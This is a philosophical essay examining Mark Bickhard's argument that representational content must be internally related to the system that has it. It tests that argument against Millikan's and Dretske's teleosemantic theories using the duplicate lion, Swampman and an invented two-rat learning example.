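# Bickhard's argument that representational content must be internal to the system that has it

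## What makes a state represent something, and what Bickhard argues

In the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state of a system that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. A person who mistakes a piece of rope on a path for a snake is in such a state. The content of the state is that a snake is there, and this content is the condition under which the state is correct. The state is a misrepresentation because its content is not true of the rope the person applies it to.

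Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, use the example to illustrate that representations are normative. A state or part is normative in this sense if it can succeed or fail at what it is supposed to do. The snake state is supposed to indicate snakes, and on this path it has failed. This does not imply anything moral. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021) points out in *Biofunctions* that a norm can be any measure from which things may depart, whether or not the departure is bad.

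A pattern of firing neurons is a physical arrangement, and most physical arrangements, such as stones and trees, are not about anything. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau (2016) finds it puzzling that such a pattern can represent how things are far away, as when someone thinks about the moons of Saturn. A theory of content has to explain why a state has any content at all and why it has that particular content. One large family of theories appeals to the past, explaining content by what evolution or learning selected the state to do. In *The Interactivist Model* (*Synthese*, 2009), Mark Bickhard argues that no fact about the past can explain content. He concludes that content must belong to the system's present organisation.

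### Why causes and correlations leave no room for error

A theory on which the snake state represents snakes simply because snakes cause it can't explain how the state could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a strict version of this idea, the "crude causal theory", on which a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes it. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat in front of her. Cats are then not always the cause of that belief, so the closest content the theory allows is "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan's belief true. Likewise, when a rope causes the snake state, the state's content becomes "a snake or a rope", so the state is not in error.

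Replacing "always" with "usually" does not help much. Suppose the snake state occurs with snakes nine times in ten and with coiled ropes the tenth time. It then occurs with snakes-or-coiled-ropes every time, and nothing in the correlations favours snakes over this closer match. Some further fact has to single out snakes as what the state is supposed to indicate.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use a row of falling dominoes to test whether it is enough to require that the state also affect a larger system. The fall of the second tile reliably indicates that the first has fallen, and it topples the third. But saying that the second tile represents the first tile's fall to the third explains nothing, because whatever the first tile contributed is already present in the second tile's motion. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya conclude that a representation must be able to occur when what it represents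 is absent. That seems right, and it makes error possible in the sense that a snake state can now occur when no snake is present. It does not yet explain why such an occurrence counts as a failure.

### Content from a history of selection

The biological notion of function allows for failure. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why its failure to pump is a malfunction. Teleosemantic theories derive content from biological function. Most of their defenders take function to be etiological, meaning that a part has the function of producing an effect because selection favoured the part's predecessors for producing that effect.

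The most developed account is Millikan's. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough definition with two clauses. First, an item has the function of doing something if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did that thing partly because of properties it shares with them, and if it exists because they did it. The second clause covers new kinds of items: if a device normally performs its function by producing items of some kind, those items inherit a function from the device. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal because the mechanism that made it has that function. Thoughts that nobody has had before can get their functions in the same way.

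Millikan looks to the past because things can fail to do what they are for. Robert Cummins had proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system containing it, so a part that cannot make the contribution has no such function. But a defective can opener that cannot open cans is still for opening cans. Clouds do contribute rain to the water cycle, yet a cloud that produces no rain has not malfunctioned. Millikan takes a thing's present dispositions to be good evidence of its purpose, but the purpose itself depends on history. An account of function that doesn't rely on history needs another way to distinguish failing to do something from merely not doing it.

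Millikan gets from function to content by considering how a representation is useful to whatever responds to it. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, illustrate the method with beavers, which slap the water with their tails when there is danger. The slapping beaver is the producer of the signal, and the beavers that hear it and flee are its consumers. Their ancestors also fled at slaps, which helped them survive when there was danger at that time and place. This past success depended on there being danger, so danger is the content of the slap. A slap with no danger near is false, even if the beaver that made it was frightened.

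Beavers also need oxygen to flee, but the slap does not represent oxygen. Millikan's explanation is that slaps vary with danger but not with the oxygen supply. A slap at another time or place corresponds to danger at that time or place. She calls such a correspondence a mapping rule. The same account applies within a single animal, where a sensory system is the producer and a motor system is the consumer. If the snake state is inherited, it represents snakes because states of its kind guided ancestors' movements successfully when, and because, there were snakes. In Fred Dretske's version, learning takes the place of evolution, and a state represents what it indicated when learning gave it control of a movement.

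### The first strand: content fixed by history is idle

Bickhard grants that theories of this kind allow for error. If content comes from the past and the thing represented is in the present, the two can easily fail to match. He objects that such content does nothing in the animal, and that the animal has no access to it. In his own theory, interactivism, representing is anticipating how interactions with the world can go.

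Bickhard presents the argument in pieces, across discussions of function, representation and particular rival theories. Here is the part about causes, put in order and with its unstated steps filled in.

1. On an etiological theory, a part has its function in virtue of the past selection of its predecessors.
2. Two organisms can be alike in everything that bears on what they do now, although one has such a history and the other has none.
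3. These two organisms will behave alike. Whether a part has an etiological function therefore makes no difference to what the organism does; the function is causally idle, or epiphenomenal.
4. On Millikan's theory representation is a kind of function, and its content depends on the same sort of history.
5. Content, on that theory, is therefore causally idle too.

Bickhard supports the second step mainly with a thought experiment about a lion that springs into existence with no past. He concludes that etiological theories fail to naturalise function, that is, to give it a place among the things that have effects in nature.

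Bickhard accepts that kidneys exist because earlier kidneys filtered blood, and he notes that nearly everything has its origin in the past. He rejects the further claim that having a function now consists in having such a history. He writes, "Etiology cannot constitute the dynamics of what it is the etiology of". One can agree with this and still ask whether a function has to be part of the dynamics, since Millikan never claimed that it was.

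Bickhard's worry also appears in Tiago Rama's *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (2024), which considers whether mainstream teleosemantics commits the "phylogeny fallacy", the mistake of using evolutionary explanations to account for how something works now. Rama requires any teleosemantic theory to analyse the present properties that make a system representational.

### Two senses of "internal"

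The rest of Bickhard's argument depends on what he means by "internal", a term he applies to relations. A thing's relation is internal if the thing could not be what it is without it; otherwise, the relation is external. This differs from the ordinary sense, in which something is internal to a system if it lies inside it, as a neuron lies inside a skull.

Bickhard gives the example of an arc of a circle. A curve cannot be that arc unless every point on it lies at the same distance from the circle's centre. The centre is not on the arc, so a relation can be internal in Bickhard's sense even when it is a relation to something outside. Conversely, a relation between two things inside the skull can be external. When one neuron makes another fire, the relation is causal, and causation is Bickhard's standard case of an external relation. The second neuron would have been the same neuron if something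 else had set it off.

Bickhard's requirement that content be internal concerns the relation between a state and its own content, which may well be about the system's surroundings. The requirement does not mean that everything relevant to content is inside the body. It is also separate from the better-known dispute over whether two beings who are physical duplicates "from the skin in" must share all their contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of teleosemantics think they need not, and many other philosophers agree.

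### The second strand: content out of the system's reach

With the relational sense in hand, the remaining steps are these.

6. If a state has only an external relation to its content, nothing about the state requires it to have that content, or any content.
7. Something else must then supply the content, and it can do so only if it already represents what the state is to stand for. It has to be an interpreter.
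8. If the interpreter's own content is external in the same way, it needs an interpreter in turn, and so on without end.
9. A system can discover its own errors only if it has access to the content of its states and can compare that content with what is actually there.
10. A system has no access to content that bears only an external relation to its states.
11. Some systems do sometimes discover their own errors. Otherwise they could not learn, or correct what they do in the light of mistakes.
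12. Some representations must therefore have content that is internally related to them, so that the states could not be what they are without it.

This argument applies to history-based content because, in Bickhard's view, very different pasts can lead to the same present organisation. The organism therefore cannot tell from its present state which past fixed its content. The argument concludes only that some representations must have content that is not borrowed. Bickhard accepts that codes borrow theirs, as Morse code does from letters that people already understand.

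The seventh step can be challenged. It moves from "the state could have lacked this content" to "someone must supply it", but many external relations hold without anyone's help. A scar caused by a burn could have been caused by a cut instead, but it is a burn scar whether or not anyone knows it. A defender of Millikan will say the same about a signal's history. Papineau presents teleosemantics as a way of stopping a regress of interpreters. On his account, a consumer interprets a state by acting in a way that suits a certain condition, without needing any further thought about that condition.

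Another difficulty is that whether a relation is internal depends on how the related thing is identified. Ryder and colleagues remark that its function is arguably what makes something a heart or a liver. If so, and if functions come from history, then nothing can be a heart without the right history, and a heart's relation to its past is internal by Bickhard's own definition. The same would be true of a representation and the past that gives it content. Bickhard avoids this by saying that historical content is externally related to the *dynamics* of the current organism. He then needs a reason to identify the state by its present dynamics and not by its biological kind. The only reason so far is the first strand of his argument, that only the present dynamics make a difference to what the organism does. If this charge of idleness fails, the second strand is much weaker against Millikan,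 though it may still work against other theories.

Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "content". In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, an earlier statement of the argument, Bickhard describes content as the system's *knowledge* of what a representation is supposed to represent. Content of that kind has to be accessible to the system, because it is hard to see how a system could know something it has no access to. Teleosemantic theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, are usually about content in the sense tied to conditions of truth or correctness, which a state could have without its owner knowing. Someone who holds such a theory can accept that a beaver has no idea what fixes the content of its tail slap and still maintain that the slap is about danger.

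Because of the eleventh step, the two sides are not simply talking about different things. Animals learn from their mistakes, and a theory of representation ought to help explain how. A correctness condition that has no effect on the animal seems to contribute nothing to that explanation. Bickhard therefore holds that any theory of representation must allow for what he calls "system detectable error". This test is demanding because access to content is not enough. The system must also compare the content with the world, which apparently takes yet more representations. Bickhard thinks every rival he discusses fails this test too, and he proposes that a system can instead compare how it anticipated an interaction would go with how it actually goes.

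### The argument in its 2022 summary

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya restate Bickhard's argument in a paragraph before making their own proposal about neural networks. Their version is easier to follow than the original but differs from it in several places.

They describe their target as the view that a frog's fly-detecting neurons represent flies because their activity "co-occurred with flies in previous generations of frogs". Few teleosemanticists would recognise their theory in this description. For Millikan, a trait has a function only if its lineage survived because of the trait's effects, in competition with rivals that lacked the trait. Co-occurrence is not enough, because the trait must have been selected *for* an effect that it caused. Content then comes from the condition that made the effect possible.

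An example from Papineau shows how much the two views can differ. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, and other monkeys look up when they hear it. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that the monkeys give the call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes prompt it far more often than eagles do. If the call meant whatever it had occurred with most often, it would mean "cloud". On a teleosemantic theory it means "eagle", because looking up helped the monkeys only when there was an eagle overhead.

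The correction leaves Bickhard's own argument standing, since he describes his opponents in terms of selection, but it makes the charge of idleness look weaker. A mere co-occurrence in the past may have caused nothing, whereas selection for an effect did have consequences. Millikan argues that whatever helped an ancestor survive also helps explain why its descendants and their traits exist. A defender of history-based content can therefore point to something that history has caused, and the dispute becomes whether this is the right kind of causal role.

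The reasoning differs as well. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya infer that history can play no causal role in the system because it is external to the system, where "external" most naturally means "outside". Bickhard explicitly sets that spatial sense aside and argues that function is idle because organisms with the same dynamics could have different pasts. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya supply the comparison with the dominoes, in which the representing is left out of the causal explanation as the first tile is. They also say that only an outside observer could grasp the relevant history, so the frog's neuron would need an observer in order to represent anything. The regress of interpreters is certainly Bickhard's, but when he discusses Millikan he concludes that content is idle, externally related and inaccessible. He develops the point about outside observers against Dretske, who ties representation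 to the best explanation of an organism's behaviour and so, Bickhard thinks, to someone who does the explaining.

Their last step goes beyond the 2009 argument. They propose that a state is supposed to indicate something for a system *to the extent that* the system can detect when it has applied the state wrongly. The snake state is supposed to indicate snakes, and not ropes, because the walker can in principle come closer and recognise the mistake. This turns Bickhard's test into a definition. For Bickhard, a theory of representation must account for the capacity to detect error, but the norm itself comes from what an activity contributes to keeping the system in existence. Under the 2022 definition, a state whose misapplications the system could never discover would not be supposed to indicate anything, and so could not be in error from the system's own point of view.

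## The duplicate lion: does evolutionary history do any causal work?

Much of Bickhard's case against history-based content rests on the charge that such content has no causal effect. He supports the charge with a story about two lions, taken from Millikan. A lion comes into existence by chance, and it matches a lion in the zoo molecule for molecule. Its heart pumps, its kidneys filter its blood, and it eats if someone throws it meat. On the etiological theory, though, its organs have no functions and its brain states have no content, because it has no ancestors whose organs selection could have favoured. If both lions leap at a shadow, only the zoo lion has mistaken the shadow for prey, because on this theory nothing in the new lion's head is about prey.

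Suppose a surgeon swaps the two lions' hearts, so that the zoo lion has a heart with no evolutionary past. On the etiological theory, nothing in its chest now has the function of pumping blood, but its blood circulates as before. Likewise, if the surgeon swapped the brain states that make the lions stalk, the zoo lion would lose a content but keep stalking. So having an etiological function, or a content that depends on one, makes no difference to what an animal does, which is what Bickhard means by calling such functions and contents idle.

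Bickhard objects to making history part of what content is, but not to the idea that content has an origin in the past. Selection explains why lions are strong, for example, but a lion's strength consists in its muscles, so the duplicate lion is as strong as the original. On the etiological theory, however, whether a heart has a function depends on its history, so even a complete inspection of the heart would not settle the question.

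The surgeon's swap changes the heart's past but not its present state. Outside thought experiments, the present state depends on the past, since there would be no lion in the zoo if hearts had never pumped blood. Selection therefore did much to cause the present heart, but it affects what the heart does now only through the heart's present state. This is true of past causes generally, just as a lamp shines the same way whether a hand or a timer switched it on. Bickhard is therefore right that an etiological function is not a present cause of what an organ does, but it is less clear that this counts against the etiological theory.

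### A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery

A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from one issued by the central bank only in where it came from, and any machine or shopkeeper that accepts one will accept the other. By the reasoning about the lions, being genuine is causally idle, and it does make no difference to what a note does in a till. Yet nobody infers that there are no genuine banknotes, or that being genuine must consist in something about the paper. If the lions are supposed to show that a property cannot consist in a history because duplicates behave alike, the same argument would wrongly show that being genuine cannot consist in a banknote's history.

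Bickhard has an answer to this example. When discussing Dretske, he grants that money has an "attributional" nature, meaning that its status depends on how people regard it. He argues that representation cannot be like this, because people must already represent things in order to attribute anything. But many historical properties don't depend on anyone attributing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions offspring and species as candidates in biology. A cub is the offspring of a particular lioness whether or not anyone knows it, and a molecular duplicate of the cub is not her offspring. If membership of a species also depends on descent, the animal in the corner is not a lion. These are ordinary facts about nature, and the story of the two lions gives no reason to deny that function is one too.

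Content poses a harder problem for the defender than function does. A biologist who says that hearts are for pumping blood need not be citing anything that makes the blood move. But people explain what animals do by what the animals represent, as when they say that the lion crept forward because it saw a zebra in the grass. If this "because" is causal, content must be able to cause things. Saidel (2001), in *Teleosemantics and the Epiphenomenality of Content*, accordingly asks naturalistic philosophers of mind to show both how content could be part of the natural world and how it can help to produce behaviour. Saidel wonders why anyone would attempt the first task while believing that content is causally idle. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists Saidel and Bickhard, with Thomas Polger and Mark Bauer, among the critics who think standard teleosemantics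 makes content causally idle.

A defender can reply that content explains when the lion's leap succeeds, even if it doesn't explain the movement. The lion's brain state makes it leap, whatever the state is about. Saying that the state represents prey tells us that the leap will end in a meal when there is prey where the lion lands. This pattern is real, and a description of nerves and muscles alone would miss it. But the duplicate lion's leaps will end in meals under the same conditions, so the pattern is a reason to assign content to both lions and gives no reason to make that content depend on the past.

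History does explain why there are animals whose states and leaps fit together so well. But explaining how a mechanism came to exist is different from explaining what triggers it on a particular occasion. Millikan can fairly say that content, as she understands it, belongs to the first kind of explanation. She then has to accept that when we say "the lion crept forward because it represented a zebra", we are not citing the content as a present cause, and many people will find that hard to accept.

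### Traits that are useful before they have a history

Bickhard also makes his case without science fiction, by pointing out that every trait has a first bearer. An example from the philosopher Karen Neander, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this version well. In it, selection in a population of antelopes favours an altered form of haemoglobin because it takes up more oxygen and so lets the animals reach richer pasture on higher ground. In the first antelope to have it, the new haemoglobin already helps, but it has no etiological function. Some generations later, the same molecule does the same thing and has an etiological function. As Bickhard sees it, the early usefulness was just as real a consequence as the later function, so the theory distinguishes the two cases even though nothing in the animals has changed.

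An etiological theorist will agree that the line doesn't mark any change in what the molecule does. Justin Garson, whom Rama quotes, says that without selection such an effect is "a lucky benefit, and not … a function". There is some reason to want this distinction, since noses are useful for holding up spectacles but few people would call that a function of the nose.

Bickhard also argues that the etiological theory is circular as an account of where norms come from. Selection can favour the new haemoglobin only because it is already useful, and usefulness, in his view, is itself normative. If so, the theory derives the norm of function from the norm of usefulness.

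This charge is weaker than the charge of idleness. Selection requires that antelopes with the new molecule leave more descendants because they have it, which is a matter of causes and numbers. One may call the molecule useful, but selection can occur without any norm the word might add. Bickhard finds a norm here because, on his theory, to serve a function is to contribute to the system's continued existence. For someone who doesn't hold that theory, the appeal to selection isn't circular. Being favoured by selection also differs from contributing to the system's continued existence, since selection can favour a trait that shortens its bearer's life if the trait brings enough extra offspring.

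### Swampman, and a version with real animals

The duplicate lion resembles a more famous case, Swampman. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him during a walk in a swamp and that, by chance, nearby matter forms a perfect replica of him. The replica greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers. Davidson raised the case as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which was historical but not based on biological functions. Critics have since used it against teleosemantics, and Hundertmark considers it by far the "scariest threat" to the standard theories.

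The Swampman case usually appeals to the intuition that anyone who talks as Swampman does must be thinking about something. Bickhard instead argues from the fact that the two lions have the same dynamics, and infers that evolutionary history makes no causal difference. This inference doesn't depend on intuitions about what the new lion is thinking, so a reply that undermines the intuition about Swampman may not affect it.

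One such reply is that intuitions about extremely unlikely creatures are weak evidence. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye comes from a process of design, if natural selection counts as one. People therefore habitually infer functions from appearances, and Neander argues that this habit misleads them about a creature that merely looks designed. Her argument is more persuasive about Swampman's eyes than about his thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Swampman has a conscious sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that something is red, which is a representation. Defenders have to deny that his present physical state is enough for consciousness, as Dretske does, or hold that he could be conscious without representing anything.

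Others reply that a theory of what representation is can give us reason to reject an intuition. If water is H2O, there could not be water without H2O, even though it was natural in 1700 to think there could. Millikan and Neander likewise hold that a Swampman with thoughts is impossible, even though he seems possible. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, also treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, and he thinks Swampman is "not even the start of an objection". But he can accept that Swampman would have beliefs, because he claims only that beliefs in the actual world are states with a history of selection, and an imaginary creature cannot refute that.

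The comparison with water is imperfect. The composition of water explains why each sample freezes and boils as it does. A history of selection does not in the same way explain what a brain state does now, because Swampman's brain states do the same things without that history. Perhaps the nature of a kind only has to explain why certain features regularly occur together. Sophisticated eyes evolved many times, and similar selection pressures explain why they are alike. That is a good reason to think history could belong to the nature of representation. It does not answer Bickhard, because it explains a pattern across many animals without giving the content of any one animal's state a causal role.

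Papineau admits that actual Swampmen would be a serious problem if there were enough of them. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been a great many. Suppose that a random mutation gives a primitive creature, C1, a new kind of inner state. The state occurs when a certain kind of thing is nearby, and it makes C1 respond in a way that helps it survive. C1 has many offspring, which inherit the state and respond in the same way. Their state has a history of selection, if a short one, so teleosemantics allows it to represent something. But the theory implies that C1's state represents nothing, because it has no such history, even though C1 and its offspring behave alike.

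Peters's argument requires only that the state does the same thing in C1 and its offspring, so it doesn't matter that the two are not molecular duplicates. The argument also holds if evolution is gradual, because on any account some state was the first to count as a representation, however little it differed from what came before. Since every type of mental representation had a first bearer, Peters concludes that creatures like C1 are too common to dismiss as exceptions.

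This does show that the problem is not confined to fiction, but C1 is much less troubling than Swampman as a test of intuition. Swampman seems to have a whole mental life, whereas C1 is a simple creature with one new link between a stimulus and a response, and it isn't shocking that this link does not yet represent anything. Peters also reports Graham Macdonald's argument that if C1's state does not represent, then representing is not what helped C1, and it is hard to see how selection for representation could begin. A defender can answer that selection favoured the state for guiding behaviour, and that states of this kind count as representations once they have been through selection. There is then no mystery about how later states came to represent when the first did not. The awkward consequence is that counting as a representation doesn't make a state any better at guiding behaviour.

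This lack of causal influence matters most to philosophers who combine teleosemantics with the view that a conscious experience is identical to a certain kind of representational content. Peters names Dretske and Michael Tye. On their combined view, the first creature with the right sort of inner state was not conscious but its descendants were, even though they all behaved alike. Consciousness would then make no difference to behaviour, yet it seems obvious that pain makes people pull their hands away from hot plates.

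Tye once suggested that a creature with no history could get its contents from whatever its states track while it is functioning well in its surroundings. In another of Peters's examples, C1 flees from a harmless, slithery animal, which wastes its energy. Later these animals catch a disease that would kill C1, so fleeing now benefits it. On Tye's suggestion, C1's state comes to represent the animals only at this point, even though C1 does exactly what it did before. Content that depends on present surroundings therefore seems to do as little causal work as content that depends on the past. Bickhard would say that a contribution to an animal's survival, unlike a history, is happening now and affects what happens next. He needs some such answer, because otherwise his argument would rule out any theory on which content depends partly on an animal's circumstances.

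### Explaining a population and explaining an animal

Rama approaches the problem from biology. In 1990, Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry introduced the term "phylogeny fallacy" for a mistake they found in developmental psychology. An example is thinking that calling the startle reflex of newborn babies innate explains how it arises. Saying that the reflex evolved describes past populations, but doesn't explain how the reflex develops in a baby or how it works. The biologist Ernst Mayr drew the same distinction between "ultimate" causes, such as natural selection, and "proximate" causes, which operate within an organism's lifetime.

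In an April 2024 draft, Rama argued that any teleosemantic theory based on natural selection must commit this fallacy to reach its goal. Rama's main conclusion in the October 2024 revision is the more cautious claim that there is a gap between what such theories explain and what they need to explain. Selection acts on populations and gives functions to types of trait, but only individuals represent or misrepresent. If a drug makes someone misperceive a plant on the balcony, the difference from yesterday, when they saw it correctly, lies in what the drug is doing now. Rama adds that human hands also evolved by selection but are not about anything, so selection cannot be what distinguishes states that represent from states that don't. On this view, teleosemantics has a worse problem than denying thoughts to Swampman, because it also fails to identify which processes in ordinary humans make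 thought possible.

The example of the hands does not work against Millikan, because she does not say that every product of selection represents. She also requires a producer and a consumer that work together, and whether an animal has that arrangement is a fact about the animal now. The drug is a better example, but it shows less than Rama needs. The drug's current action explains why the person is in that state, but not why being in that state counts as an error when only a plant is there. Millikan turned to history to answer that second question.

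In *Whose purposes?*, González de Prado Salas gives a version of the difficulty that avoids this reply. He argues that the purposes evolution provides belong to lineages, not to individual organisms or their traits. If that is right, a lion that leaps at a shadow has failed by its lineage's standard, but it remains to be shown that it has failed by any standard of its own. This seems closer to Bickhard's real complaint than the phylogeny fallacy does. Rama keeps a role for history, holding that there would be no purposes in the present without some past process biased towards adaptation. He suggests replacing natural selection with "lineage explanations", which trace how a mechanism changed from one generation to the next.

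### Optimised by a past, or only by structure

In a recent internet forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski starts from the idea that a thing's meaning is what something has optimised it to reflect. James Diacoumis had objected that nothing has optimised Swampman's thoughts. Demski responds by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically* optimised if some process, such as selection, made it fit its purpose. It is *structurally* optimised if assuming that it serves a purpose is a good way to predict what it is like, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense.

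Each choice has an unwelcome consequence. Somewhere in the universe, at some moment, the atoms of a gas will spell out "1+1=2" by chance. If meaning requires historical optimisation, this pattern means nothing, but neither do Swampman's first thoughts. If it requires only structural optimisation, Swampman's first thoughts have meaning, but the pattern in the gas is also a true statement. Demski is content to let people choose. He also notes that the two cases soon diverge. The gas disperses at once, while Swampman looks around and his brain begins to adjust his thoughts to what he finds, so they soon have a history of optimisation too.

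Diacoumis does not accept that we must choose. From his first moment, Swampman has both a producer and a consumer of inner states, as a normal animal does. The gas has neither, so if someone later reads the pattern as a sum, the content comes from the reader. On this proposal, content depends on the role a state now plays between its producer and its consumer, and no past optimisation is necessary. This seems the better way to separate the two cases, because it relies on a real difference between Swampman and the gas. It would also allow the new lion to be mistaken about the shadow. But Diacoumis sees a difficulty. In the usual theory, the consumer is the one for whose benefit selection shaped the signal. Without that history, several consumers might fit the same process equally well, and some present fact about the system would have to determine which is the right one.

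## The learned signal: does learning history do any causal work?

Natural selection shaped the zoo lion's ancestors and affected the lion only through inheritance, whereas learning changes the animal that learns. When a rat has learned to press a lever when it sees a lamp, its brain is different because of pellets it ate itself. If any history affects what an animal does, this kind should. Rama's objection that selection acts on populations, while only individuals represent, does not apply to learning.

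Fred Dretske built a theory of content on learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). O'Brien (2015) reports in *How Does Mind Matter?* that Dretske approved of David Armstrong's description of beliefs as "maps by which we steer". On this view, a belief has to guide what its owner does, and Dretske wanted to show that what the belief is about helps explain why it guides its owner as it does.

Dretske's theory starts from indication, a relation that holds when one thing reliably goes with another, as smoke goes with fire. Indication, like causation or correlation, leaves no room for error, so Dretske distinguishes indicating something from having the function of indicating it. Suppose an inner state, C, indicates a condition in the animal's surroundings, F, and a movement, M, benefits the animal only if F holds. Learning then puts C in control of M because C indicates F. C thereby acquires the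 function of indicating F, and from then on it represents F. If C later occurs without F, it has failed to perform its function, and the animal has misrepresented its surroundings.

Dretske often illustrates the theory with a thermostat. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical circuit, which lights the furnace. The manufacturer put the strip in the circuit because its bending indicates the temperature, so indicating the temperature is its function. In an animal, learning does the manufacturer's job without anyone having to make a choice.

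Later teleosemantic theories still give learning a role. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* takes a similar view to *Explaining Behavior* and holds that a trained rat's capacity to press a lever has a function in the same sense that a heart does. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) lists learning with feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection and contributions to an organism's persistence.

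### Triggering causes and structuring causes

Dretske knew of the charge that content has no causal role, and *It Is What You Think* quotes his own 1990 statement of it. A brick breaks a window because of its weight and speed, not because it came from Hoboken. Perhaps beliefs cause actions in the same way, and the fact that they are beliefs is as irrelevant as where the brick came from.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, replies that there are two things to explain whenever one event sets off another. In his example, moving a computer mouse is the *triggering* cause of the cursor's movement, and it explains why the cursor moves now. The hardware and programming are the *structuring* causes, and they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than changing the volume or doing nothing. In an animal, a biological event triggers the movement,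 but facts about what the event represents can be among the structuring causes.

This reply depends on what Dretske means by behaviour. He takes behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state, C, brings about a movement, M. The thermostat's behaviour is its lighting the furnace, and the furnace's ignition is only the last part of that process. Explaining an animal's behaviour therefore means explaining why C brings about M. If the animal learned this response, the explanation has to mention what happened during learning.

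The distinction is the best answer to the charge that learning history does no causal work, because Dretske can accept what the duplicate lion seemed to show, that an animal's present physical state is enough to produce its next movement. He claims that history played its causal role earlier, when the connection between C and M formed.

### Two rats with the same wiring

An invented example helps to show how much this claim establishes. A rat called Lena lives in a cage with a lamp, a lever and a feeder behind the left wall. The lamp produces a state C in her brain. If she presses the lever (M) when the left feeder is full (F), a pellet drops into her tray. In each of 100 training trials, the lamp comes on and Lena presses the lever, at first out of curiosity. The left feeder is full in 90 trials and empty in 10.

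Suppose each press that brings a pellet strengthens the connection from C to M by 1, each press that brings nothing weakens it by 1, and its strength starts at 0. After training its strength is 90 − 10 = 80. Suppose also that C alone makes Lena press once the strength reaches 50. If the feeder is full on a proportion *p* of the 100 trials, the final strength is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. C alone therefore comes to make Lena press only if *p* is at least 0.75. If the feeder had been full on half the trials, the strength would have ended at 0.

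Rita, a rat just like Lena, has a feeder behind the right wall instead. Her lamp goes with the right feeder being full (G) on 90 of 100 trials. She gets the same kind of pellets, in the same kind of tray, on the same trials as Lena. Rita's connection therefore also ends at 80, and by stipulation the two brains are alike in every other respect.

On Dretske's theory C represents in Lena that the left feeder is full, and in Rita that the right feeder is full. C goes with the lamp even more reliably than with either feeder, but a lit lamp does not by itself make a press succeed. A full feeder does, which is why the theory picks the feeder. (In his strict sense of the word, C would have to go with a full feeder every time in order to indicate it. Bickhard reads indication as correlation, and the example follows him.)

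Each rat now goes into a new cage with both feeders, the left one empty and the right one full. When the lamp comes on, both rats press, both get a pellet, and both connections rise to 81. Yet according to the theory, only Lena has made a mistake. The difference in what their states represent does not affect the press, its result, or what the rats learn from it.

The history still explains something. If someone asks why the lamp makes Lena press the lever, a good answer is that in her old cage the lamp usually came on when the left feeder was full. For Rita, the answer mentions the right feeder. Both answers are true, and they name different causes of the same result. Similarly, if a match burns down one barn and lightning burns down another, the match is still a cause even if the heaps of ash are identical.

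### Can the "because" be causal?

Bickhard objects to Dretske's claim that C comes to cause M "because of what it indicates about F". He argues that this "because" cannot be causal, since the animal has no access to the correlation between C and F. It can't tell that the correlation exists or what C is correlated with. Bickhard infers that neither fact can have any causal consequences in the animal. Only someone who observes both the animal and its surroundings could connect C with F, so Bickhard also thinks that Dretske's account needs an outside explainer.

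The inference from "no access" to "no consequences" is not valid as it stands. Carbon monoxide can kill a sleeper who has no way of knowing it is in the room. By "access", Bickhard may mean only a causal route from the correlation into the animal, but Lena's training contains such a route. When the feeder is full, a press brings a pellet, and the pellet strengthens the connection. How often this happens depends on how often the lamp and the full feeder go together. The correlation therefore determines whether Lena's connection ends at 80 or at 0, even if she knows nothing about it.

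Bickhard could answer that individual events affect Lena's brain, such as the pellet on the thirty-seventh trial, but the correlation does not. The "90 per cent" merely summarises what happened over 100 trials. Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute about natural selection, which *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) applies to theories of content. "Causalists" hold that selection is a cause of evolutionary change in a population. "Statisticalists" hold that the causes all lie in the lives of individual organisms and that selection is a statistical description of the combined outcome. The paper sides with the statisticalists and argues that, if they are right, natural selection cannot supply the causal basis that teleosemantics needs.

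Learning is less exposed to this challenge than evolution because all 100 trials change the same brain, and the changes accumulate. It is also normal to cite a pattern as a cause. For example, a farm may fail because rain seldom came when the seed was in the ground. No single dry day ruined the farm, and the pattern is nothing over and above the days, but the explanation is still causal because the farm would have survived if rain had come more often at those times.

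On the interventionist account of causation, one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first, while holding other relevant things fixed, would change the second. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, use this account to argue that some representations have effects through their similarity to what they represent. A more accurate map makes a traveller more likely to arrive, so the map's similarity to the terrain is causally relevant to the traveller's success.

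Applied to Lena, the test gives a mixed result:

- If the experimenter makes the left feeder full on only 50 of the training trials, the connection ends at 0. The strength of the correlation is therefore causally relevant to the wiring.
- If the experimenter replaces the left feeder with a right one and keeps the pellets coming on the same trials, the connection still ends at 80. Which feeder the lamp goes with is not relevant, provided that the pellets arrive as before.
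- If the connection already stands at 80, then supposing a different past for it changes nothing about Lena's next press.

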